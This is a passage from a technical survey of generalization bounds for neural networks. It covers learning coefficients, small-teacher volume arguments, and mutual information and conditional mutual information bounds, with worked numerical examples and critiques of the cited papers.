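The constants are large, however. For squared loss with predictions between −B and B and noise variance σ², Wang and Yang prove the assumption with L = 32B² + 4σ², which is 33 when B = 1 and σ² = 0.25. If λ = 100 and n = 10,000, the λ term alone is 12.2, which is more than the largest possible excess squared error, 4. With a million examples, the λ term is 0.18.

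For classification with the logistic loss, the proof of the assumption applies only near the best predictor and only if each label has probability at least τ for every input. The constant is L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)), or about 800 for τ = 0.01. The result therefore excludes tasks in which the input determines the label, as it often nearly does in image recognition.

### Matrix completion and ReLU networks

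Wang and Yang calculate λ exactly for low-rank matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a large table from a sample of noisy entries. The model writes a d₁ × d₂ table as a product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, and the true table has rank r, which is smaller than H. If the table is much taller than it is wide (H ≤ d₁ − d₂ + r), then

λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2

For example, suppose 1,000 users rate 50 films, with H = 20 and r = 5. The model has 21,000 parameters, so d/2 is 10,500, but λ is only 2,950.

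This saving doesn't yet give a useful guarantee. With 20,000 observed ratings, λ ln n is about 29,000 nats, or 1.5 nats per rating, before we multiply by 4L. The constant C also contains a term of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. In the example, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 420,000, 20 times the number of parameters. The numerical factor in front is not explicit in the proof, but a term of this size would far outweigh λ ln n at any realistic sample size.

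Nagayasu and Watanabe derived an upper limit on λ for ReLU networks. If a smaller ReLU network generates the correct outputs, apart from noise, then λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network. Suppose that smallest network has 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, which makes 7,861 parameters. Then λ is at most about 3,930, even if we train a network with 600 hidden units and 471,601 parameters.

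A surplus ReLU unit can add nothing to λ because it outputs zero on every input if its bias is negative enough, and its other weights can then vary without effect. The prior probability of this region does not shrink as n grows, but the region still adds to C. If each of the 590 surplus units has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, the chance that all of them are is e⁻²⁷¹⁷. So even if the leading term of a bound does not depend on the size of the network, its constant still can, and Wang and Yang give no value for the constant in the ReLU case.

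Their theorem covers the Gibbs posterior, not a network trained by SGD, and evaluating it requires λ, which depends on the unknown true function.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

We can estimate λ from the temperature curve, since the mean training loss is the derivative of −ln Z. If −ln Z grows like λ ln β plus β times the lowest training loss, then

λ ≈ β · (mean training loss − lowest training loss)

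Catoni's empirical dimension is the largest value of the same product. To estimate the product for a trained network, researchers usually run Langevin dynamics from the trained weights, with an extra force that keeps the samples nearby, and compare the samples' average loss with the loss at the trained weights. They commonly set β = n/ln n, a choice that comes from Watanabe's theory.

The estimate depends on how well the sampler explores the region, and it describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network. If training has not reached a minimum, the samples can have a lower loss than the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. Matrix factorisation is a good test case because we know its exact λ. For ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe's limit gives only a one-sided check, and only if we know the network that generated the data. Wang and Yang consider λ hard to estimate from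 data because it depends on the true distribution.

Even with a perfect sampler, the product may differ from λ. In the earlier example with a million weights, the product at β = 50,000 is 750, although λ is 500,000. Each direction that the data constrain at that temperature adds one half to the product. For a bound at the same temperature, the product is more relevant than λ.

Harel and colleagues' MNIST runs give a rough idea of the scale in a real network. Multiplying β by the training error gives about 190 at β = 0.03n and 1,080 at β = 2n, both far below half the number of weights, which is 182,500. Only the order of magnitude is informative, because the error rate is not the loss in the exponent and the runs may not have converged. The product also keeps rising with β, so no single λ describes the whole range.

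### Small teachers inside large networks

We can also show that the good weights have enough volume by counting some of them. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) considers a two-class task in which a small "teacher" network gives the correct label for every input. A larger "student" network learns by drawing random weights from the prior until it fits all the training data.

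Let p be the prior probability that the student computes the same function as the teacher. Every such student fits any training set, so the students with zero training error have a prior probability of at least p, and the KL is at most ln(1/p). We can also see this from the union bound. The search takes about 1/p draws or fewer on average, and we could have made the list of draws before seeing the data. Choosing from a list of 1/p networks adds about ln(1/p) nats. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the selected network has an error below

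( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draws.

To find a lower limit on p, let each weight and bias take one of v values, including zero, with equal probability. The student has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of W units and one output. The teacher has only 10 units in each hidden layer. The activation function has to map zero to zero, as ReLU does. The student computes the teacher's function if:

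- ten units in each hidden layer, and the output unit, have the teacher's weights and biases
- every weight from a surplus unit to one of the ten units in the next layer, or to the output, is zero

All the other weights are free, because the surplus units no longer affect the output. These conditions fix 10 × 785 numbers in the first hidden layer, 10(W + 1) in the second and W + 1 in the output layer. The total is 7,861 + 11W, and each condition holds with probability 1/v, so

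ln(1/p) ≤ (7,861 + 11W) ln v

The count is lower if each unit also has a scale factor that multiplies its weighted input, as in networks with batch normalisation. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero then switches it off, which takes only two conditions, however many units it feeds into. The total becomes 7,952 + 4W.

The table shows the resulting bounds for 2-bit weights (v = 4), n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, assuming such a teacher exists.

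| Width W | Student's parameters | ln(1/p), plain | Bound, plain | ln(1/p), with scales | Bound, with scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89,000 | 12,400 | 0.21 | 11,600 | 0.19 |
| 600 | 0.83 million | 20,000 | 0.33 | 14,400 | 0.24 |
| 6,000 | 41 million | 102,000 | vacuous | 44,300 | vacuous |

With scale factors, a student with nine times as many parameters has an error bound only about five percentage points higher. But the widest student's bound is higher than the error rate of random guessing, with or without scale factors.

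The prior here is uniform over weights but far from uniform over functions. A function that a narrow network can compute gets much more prior probability, because many of the student's weights can take any value without changing the function. Coin-flip labels don't get this extra probability, and fitting 60,000 of them typically requires a KL of at least about 41,600 nats, which puts the bound at 0.69 or higher.

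### Do small teachers exist?

The teacher only has to exist, whereas a compression bound requires us to find the short description. But we can't compute the teacher-based bound without knowing the teacher's size.

Buzaglo and colleagues therefore calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the ImageNet test error of standard networks with 2-bit weights. For ResNet18, with an error of about 30 per cent, the teacher could have an eighth of the channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 25 per cent, it could have a twentieth of the channels and 159,000 parameters.

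These teachers would have to classify every image correctly. At 2 bits per weight, the larger one would take up about 60 kilobytes. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that no network has achieved zero test error even on MNIST, and that ordinary training might not find such a small teacher even if one existed. The calculation shows how small the teacher would need to be, but isn't evidence that one exists.

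The result also concerns a learner that nobody could run. In the second row of the table, with scale factors, the argument guarantees success only after about 10⁶²³² draws. Chiang and others, whom Buzaglo and colleagues cite, found in experiments that networks selected this way generalise about as well as those trained by SGD. However, the search is feasible with at most a few dozen training examples.

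Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, provided the training points stay some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. The student's weights then only need to be close to the teacher's. With Gaussian inputs, they found that the points' distance from these boundaries was near the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than for discrete weights.

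### Teachers that make mistakes

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, removed the requirement that the teacher be perfect. They replaced random guessing with a draw from the Gibbs posterior. For any teacher w*, let p(w*) be the prior probability of the students that compute the same function. Keeping only those students in the partition function gives Z ≥ p(w*) exp(−βR̂(w*)), so

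−(1/β) ln Z ≤ R̂(w*) + ln(1/p(w*))/β

Substituting this into Catoni's bound gives a bound on the error of a single draw. The inequality holds for every teacher at once, so we can use the one that best balances training error and size. Bazinet and colleagues note that we can look for a teacher by pruning a larger network.

In slides about the paper, Dziugaite and Roy give an MNIST example in which a teacher with 3,167 parameters had an error of 0.145, and the bound was 0.374. The bound assumes that rounding the weights to 4 bits would not raise the error, which they had not tested. They also say that the bounds are tightest when the student is no larger than the teacher, so the method explains mild overparameterisation better than extreme overparameterisation.

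The same inequality connects teachers with flat minima. Because −(1/β) ln Z is the minimum of R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β over Q, we can replace the teacher with any distribution over weights, such as a Gaussian around a trained network. A Gaussian posterior found by numerical search therefore also gives a guarantee for the Gibbs posterior, even if we never sample from it.

Dziugaite and Roy use teachers to measure how complex a dataset is. Let C(ε) be the number of parameters in the smallest network whose error is within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants, and the dependence on the student's size, their bound on the excess error is the smallest value over ε of

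ε + √( εC(ε)/n )

If C(ε) grows like ε^{−a}, the two terms balance when ε^{a+1} = 1/n, so the error falls like n^{−1/(a+1)}. Researchers observe this kind of power law when they train networks on more data.

Conversely, if the excess error falls only like n^{−0.1}, then C(ε) must grow at least about as fast as ε⁻⁹, so halving the excess error requires a teacher about 512 times larger. But the observed power laws come from networks trained by gradient descent, while the bound applies to draws from a Gibbs posterior, so the slow decline in error could be due to the training method instead of the data.

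### Putting the prior on data instead of weights

In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) tries to remove the number of parameters from the bound completely. The method starts from a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over data distributions. It has a base distribution F₀ and a concentration α, which acts like a number of imaginary examples drawn from F₀.

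We get a prior over weights by drawing a random data distribution from this Dirichlet process and training a network on it. We get a posterior the same way, after updating the process with the n training examples. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the two weight distributions is at most the KL between the two Dirichlet processes, which doesn't depend on the network.

To calculate the KL, Vashishtha divides the space of examples into K cells and compares the prior and posterior distributions of the cell probabilities. The KL then has an exact formula, which depends on each cell's base probability, the number of training examples in each cell, and α. On MNIST, with 256 cells and α = 10, the reported bounds are 16.1 per cent for a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters and 8.8 per cent for a convolutional network with 4.2 million. For all six networks tested, the bound is the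 training error plus 8.70 percentage points, which corresponds to a KL of about 900 nats.

However, the proof contains an error. Grouping examples into cells discards information, so the KL between cell probabilities is a lower bound on the KL between the Dirichlet processes. The proof requires an upper bound on the KL between the weight distributions, but the cell formula doesn't provide one. If the base distribution is continuous, the KL between the Dirichlet processes is infinite, because every distribution drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples, while a draw from the prior almost never does.

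This bound fails for random labels, as Than and Phan's does. The cells in the MNIST experiment divide the images without regard to their labels, so a network that memorised random labels would get a bound of about 9 per cent, but its true error would be 90 per cent.

The bound would be valid for a learner given only the number of examples in each cell, but with these cells it would have no access to the labels. Alternatively, we could keep the full KL and make it finite by assuming a finite list of possible examples. With a million equally likely labelled images in the base distribution, α = 10 and 60,000 different training examples, the full KL is about 9.9 nats per example. The binary-kl bound on the population error is then above 0.9999 even at zero training error. This version doesn't depend on the number of parameters either, but its KL includes the information needed to specify every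 training example.

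## Mutual information bounds and learnable problems where they fail

A better prior might tighten a loose PAC-Bayes bound. Mutual information bounds show how much a prior fixed in advance can help, because they use the best such prior. Researchers have also used these bounds to find problems that are easy to learn but for which bounds of this kind are useless.

### The best fixed prior

As the section on priors showed, the fixed prior with the smallest expected KL is P*, the average of the learner's posterior Q_S over training sets S. With this prior, the expected KL is the mutual information between the weights W and the training set:

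I(W;S) = E_S[KL(Q_S‖P*)]

*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) uses this identity to derive PAC-Bayes and mutual information bounds from a single inequality. The mutual information is zero if the learner ignores its data, and at most ln M if it selects one of M predictors.

To get a bound, we can apply the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof with P* as the prior and F = β(R − R̂). For each training set,

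β E_{W∼Q_S}[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ KL(Q_S‖P*) + ln E_{W∼P*}[e^F]

Now we average over training sets. The KL term becomes I(W;S). Since the logarithm is concave, the average of the last term is at most the logarithm of the average, which Hoeffding's lemma limits to β²/8n for losses in [0,1]. The expected gap is therefore at most I(W;S)/β + β/8n. The best β is √(8n·I(W;S)), which gives

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √( I(W;S) / 2n )

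The same argument with the sign of F reversed bounds the absolute value. Xu and Raginsky (2017) proved this bound in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extending earlier work by Russo and Zou on finite classes. The bound contains no δ because the proof doesn't use Markov's inequality. The proof also doesn't need a grid of β values, because I(W;S) doesn't depend on which training set we draw.

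In the example with 20 coin-flip labels and a million guessing predictors, I(W;S) is at most 13.8 nats, so the bound is 0.59. The true gap is about one half.

The bound covers only the average gap. The KL can be 20 times its average on 5 per cent of training sets, and the guarantee for a single training set has to allow for this. To keep the gap below α with probability 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky need

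n = (2/α²) · ( I(W;S)/δ + ln(2/δ) )

examples, so at δ = 0.05 the information counts 20 times over. In a PAC-Bayes bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm.

A more serious limitation is that P* depends on the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute I(W;S) from one training set. This means mutual information can't certify the population error of a particular network, although it can help explain why a learner generalises.

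### The exact gap of a Gibbs posterior

For Gibbs posteriors, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, replaced the upper bound with an equation. It involves a second quantity, the KL divergence with its arguments swapped:

L(W;S) = E_S[KL(P*‖Q_S)]

Information theorists call it lautum information, which is "mutual" spelled backwards. The expected gap of the Gibbs posterior is

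E[R(W) − R̂(W)] = ( I(W;S) + L(W;S) ) / β

To prove this, we compare two situations. In the first, W comes from the posterior for S. In the second, W comes from the posterior for some other, independent training set. The sum I + L equals the average of ln G_β(W) in the first situation minus its average in the second, where

ln G_β(W) = ln P(W) − βR̂(W) − ln Z

W and S each have the same distribution in both situations, so the terms ln P(W) and ln Z cancel. This leaves β times the difference in average loss on S, and that difference is the expected gap. The proof doesn't require a bounded loss or independent examples. It also shows that the expected gap of a Gibbs posterior is never negative.

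We can check the formula on the lookup table with random labels from the section on Gibbs posteriors. Averaging over the labels makes every entry a fair coin again, so P* is the prior. If q is the training error, then I(W;S) = n·kl(q‖1/2) and L(W;S) = n·kl(1/2‖q).

| β/n | I/n | L/n | Exact gap, (I + L)/β | √(I/2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 1.325 | 0.482 | 0.549 |
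| 10 | 0.693 | 4.307 | 0.500 | 0.588 |

Since L is never negative, the formula implies that I(W;S) is at most β times the gap. Substituting this into the upper bound √(I/2n) shows that the gap is at most β/2n, a limit that is easier to use. If L is at least C times I, the limit improves to β/(2n(1 + C)). In the lookup table, L is at least as large as I, so the gap is at most β/4n. At β = n this limit is 0.25, and the true gap is 0.231. But the limit β/2n doesn't depend on the labels, so at low temperatures it fails for the same reason as the second-law bound.

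The exact formula has no such problem at large β. Aminian and colleagues work it out for a learner that estimates the mean of d-dimensional data with squared loss. If each coordinate has variance σ_Z² in the data and σ₀² under a Gaussian prior, the expected gap is

2dσ₀²σ_Z² / ( n(σ₀² + 1/2β) )

As β grows, the posterior concentrates on a single point and the gap approaches 2dσ_Z²/n, which is 0.02 for 10 coordinates of variance 1 and 1,000 examples. But for Gaussian data, I(W;S) grows without limit, like (d/2) ln β. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022), studies this limit more generally.

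### Why the information can be infinite

A training run with a fixed random seed and no added noise returns a single weight vector for each training set. If the data are continuous, P* usually assigns probability zero to each individual weight vector. The KL divergence from P* is then infinite for every training set, and so is I(W;S).

The mutual information can be infinite even when the learner just averages n real numbers. The digits of the average can continue forever, and the later ones carry information about the data without noticeably affecting the loss. Rounding the weights or adding noise to them makes the information finite. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) adds noise that exists only in the analysis and can adapt to the course of training.

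Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, changed the question instead. Imagine drawing n pairs of examples and flipping a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other example is called a ghost. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights carry about the coin flips U, for someone who already knows all the pairs:

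CMI = I(W; U | pairs)

Conditional mutual information can't exceed n ln 2 nats, or one bit per pair of examples, even for a deterministic learner with continuous weights. Banerjee and Montúfar describe it as a test of whether someone could recognise the training examples rather than reconstruct them.

The bound follows from the same argument as before. Once the pairs are fixed, the difference between the ghost's loss and the training example's loss lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a single loss. Hoeffding's lemma therefore gives β/2n in place of β/8n, and choosing the best β gives

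E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √( 2·CMI / n )

The prior in this argument may depend on all 2n examples, as long as it doesn't depend on the coin flips. Allowing this dependence keeps the information finite, but the bound can still be vacuous. If the weights carry one bit per pair, the bound is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. It falls below 1 only when they carry less than about 0.72 bits per pair.

### Thresholds on a line

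*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail on one of the simplest problems in learning theory. Inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N. The correct label is −1 up to some unknown threshold and +1 above it. Any learner that returns a threshold consistent with its training data needs fewer than 50 examples to bring its error below one quarter with 99 per cent confidence, however large N is.

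A learner places its threshold at the largest training input labelled −1. If inputs are uniform, the true threshold is N/2 and there are 50 examples, the learner's expected error is about 2 per cent. Its output varies over a range of roughly N/50 positions, so I(W;S) is about ln(N/50) + 1. For N = 10⁶, I(W;S) is 10.9 nats and the mutual information bound is 0.33. For N = 10¹⁰⁰, I(W;S) is 227 nats and the bound is 1.5.

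This learner can easily fix the problem by rounding its threshold to one of 100 evenly spaced values. The KL from a uniform prior on those values is then at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for any N. The same approach works for any input distribution we know in advance, because a short list of thresholds can always approximate all the others. So no single distribution is hard for every learner.

Livni and Moran therefore choose the distribution after seeing the learner. If a learner rounds to a grid, for instance, we can put all the inputs between two neighbouring grid points, so that rounding destroys the information the learner needs. For an arbitrary learner, they use Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. With it they find a large set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training inputs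 and their labels, rather than on the inputs' values.

The hard distribution is uniform on that set, with the true threshold in the middle. A successful learner must answer +1 with probability near 0 at one end of the set and near 1 at the other. Since only the order of the inputs matters, this probability can change noticeably only at the n training inputs, so it must jump by order 1/n at one or more of them. If we move that training input without changing the order, the jump moves with it. Each position leads to a different posterior, and no prior can be close to all of them, so the KL grows at least like the logarithm of the number of positions, divided by about n².

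As a result, for every learner and every sample size, there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the error exceeds 1/4 or the KL is as large as we like. This holds even if the prior depends on the distribution, as P* does, so I(W;S) can also be arbitrarily large. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the failure to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, meaning every class for which an adversary who presents examples one at a time can force any number of mistakes.

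The theorem is weak for numbers of a realistic size. Ramsey theory guarantees a set so much smaller than N that, with 50 examples, the theorem applies only if N exceeds a tower of 50 exponentials. If inputs are 64-bit numbers, as they might be on a computer, a uniform prior over all 2⁶⁴ thresholds gives a KL of 44 nats. With 1,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05, the ordinary binary-kl bound is then 5 per cent. Livni and Moran describe the weak dependence on N as perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

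Even when N is unlimited, a prior that depends on part of the data avoids the problem. Xu and Raginsky analyse a learner that uses the first half of its data to make a short list of classifiers, one for each way of labelling those inputs, and the second half to choose among them. With 1,000 examples, the first half has 500 inputs, which a threshold can label in only 501 ways. The conditional version of their bound then limits the expected gap on the second half to √(ln 501/1,000), or 0.08.

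Conditional mutual information (CMI) gives a bound without splitting the data. The learner that returns the largest training input labeled negative always picks one of the 2n inputs in the pairs, or a default value if no label is negative. Its CMI is therefore at most ln(2n + 1), which gives a bound of 0.12 for 1,000 examples. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) states that CMI bounds can achieve tight learning rates for every class with finite VC dimension.

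### Convex problems in many dimensions

In convex optimisation, a learner can reveal its entire training set and still generalise well. The learner chooses a weight vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and the loss on each example is a convex function of w with bounded slope. SGD gets within ε of the best risk after about 1/ε² examples, regardless of d. Some other methods, including plain gradient descent, can overfit unless the number of examples grows with d. Livni considers this a good model of overparameterisation because success depends on the algorithm, not only on the number of parameters.

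Suppose each example z has d coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Let the loss be ‖w − z‖², which lies between 0 and 4, and let the learner output the mean of its training examples. With 1,000 examples and a million dimensions, the expected gap is 2/n, or 0.002. But each coordinate of the mean contributes about 4.2 nats to I(W;S), for a total of 4.2 million nats. The mutual information bound for a loss with this range is about 180.

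Conditioning on pairs doesn't help in this example. The inner product of w with a training example is larger than its inner product with a ghost by about 1/n, or 0.001, and the random variation is only about 1/√(nd), or 0.00003. Someone who has the weights and the pairs can therefore tell almost without error which example in each pair was in the training set. The CMI is almost n ln 2, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

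Perhaps a different learner could be just as accurate while revealing less. Livni proved that this is impossible in general for ordinary mutual information. In his construction, each coordinate is a coin with an unknown bias, and an accurate learner must estimate most of the biases. A result from privacy research, the fingerprinting lemma, shows that any estimate of a bias that is much better than a guess must be correlated with the coin flips behind it. Correlation requires some information, and adding it up over all the coordinates gives

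I(W;S) ≥ constant × d / (ε⁵n⁶)

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed sample size and accuracy, the required information therefore grows in proportion to d, although the number of examples needed to learn does not. The explicit constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem concerns how the information scales and gives no useful numbers for an actual network.

Adding noise can't avoid this result. Livni explains that Langevin training would need noise that grows with the dimension to keep the mutual information small, and that this much noise would lead to a high training error. The MNIST experiments with Langevin dynamics showed a milder form of this trade-off.

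Before Livni's paper, Haghifam and co-authors had found a convex problem on which gradient descent generalises but bounds based on mutual information and conditional mutual information (CMI) both fail. Their result covers gradient descent and noisy variants of it. Livni's applies to every accurate learner but does not cover CMI, and he asked whether any learner with optimal accuracy could have a CMI that grows more slowly than √n. A learner that trains on only √n of its n examples has a CMI of at most √n ln 2, but it is less accurate because it ignores the rest.

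Attias and co-authors showed in 2024 that, for a linear loss and enough dimensions, any learner that uses the optimal number of examples has a conditional mutual information (CMI) proportional to the number of training examples, n, on some distribution, so the CMI bound doesn't shrink as n grows. They also showed that an adversary can use the weights to identify a constant fraction of the training examples with few false positives.

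### Attempts to repair the bounds

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that these failures come from measuring the information in the whole weight vector w. With a linear loss, the generalization gap depends only on the inner product of w with the difference between the training mean and the true mean. A random projection preserves inner products on average, so they project w onto a single random line, add noise, and bound the CMI of the resulting number. They then add a term for how much the projection and noise change the gap.

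For both Attias's and Livni's problems, the new bound is proportional to 1/√n for every learner, distribution and dimension. The information-theoretic method therefore works on these problems after all, but it gives little new insight into generalisation there. Livni had already noted that a standard argument about linear predictors limits the gap to order 1/√n for every learner, and a bound that holds for all learners can't explain why some do better than others.

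Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that good generalisation does not require memorisation, because the compressed learner has nearly the same gap and no adversary can reliably identify its training examples. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Attias and co-authors, which requires weight vectors of limited length, because the compressed learner's weight vectors can be much longer.

Another possible repair is to replace the information in W with the information in the n differences between the paired losses. The CMI gap is an average of these differences, and they never carry more information than W. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that this repair also fails for a family of convex problems that includes logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If the dimension is at least a constant multiple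 of n, then for every learner with optimal accuracy and weights in the unit ball, there is a distribution on which the loss differences carry on the order of n bits. The usual bound therefore stays above a constant, while the true gap is at most of order 1/√n.

A tiny difference can reveal a coin flip as clearly as a large one. In the example with the training mean, the two losses in a pair typically differ by about 2/n, but the sign of the difference shows which example was in the training set. The bound multiplies the information by the largest possible difference instead of the typical one. Yueksel shows that scaling by the typical size gives a bound of the right order, on average over the family of distributions. However, the typical size is already a bound of that order without any information term.

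### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data

The results so far concern information and KL divergence. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any bound computed from the training set and the learned predictor, whatever its formula, can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions. They call a setting overparameterised if no learner given n examples can do well on all the distributions under consideration.

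Suppose a class of classifiers can produce every labelling of d equally likely inputs, and the training set contains at most half of these inputs. A learner returns a classifier h that fits the training data. The error of h is zero if its labels are all correct, but averages at least one quarter if the correct labels of the unseen inputs are random. The training set and h can be the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone is off by at least 1/8 in one case.

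Gastpar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the VC dimension is d and n is at most d/2, no estimate can reliably come within about 1/8 of the population error, and any estimate fails for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their construction. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST networks probably meet the condition on n, since the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. But most labellings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, so the 49 per cent figure mainly reflects problems unlike image recognition. A PAC-Bayes bound can still be tight when the labels have structure and the prior suits it.

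Knowing the algorithm only partly helps. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier learns nothing, though its training error is an excellent estimate of its population error. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for certain rich classes, an algorithm can't both learn a suitable part of the class and have a bound that is tight for every distribution.

Their main example is the class of parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of the input bits in some chosen subset are 1. With few examples, many parities fit the data. Suppose a learner prefers a certain collection of parities, large enough that one of them fits many possible training sets. If the true parity is in the collection, the learner can find it and make no errors. If it isn't, the learner may still find a parity that fits, but any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so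 its error is one half. The training data may look the same in both cases, and any estimate of the error from that data is then off by at least one quarter in one of them. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the corresponding bound is 0.45.

This argument doesn't apply to a learner that has enough data to set some aside for testing, because the test examples would show that the parity is wrong. It also doesn't apply to the mutual information I(W;S), which depends on both the algorithm and the data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend developing bounds for specific combinations of the two. For the learners in their theorem, though, any such bound that is tight must rely on an assumption about the distribution that no one can confirm from the training set alone.
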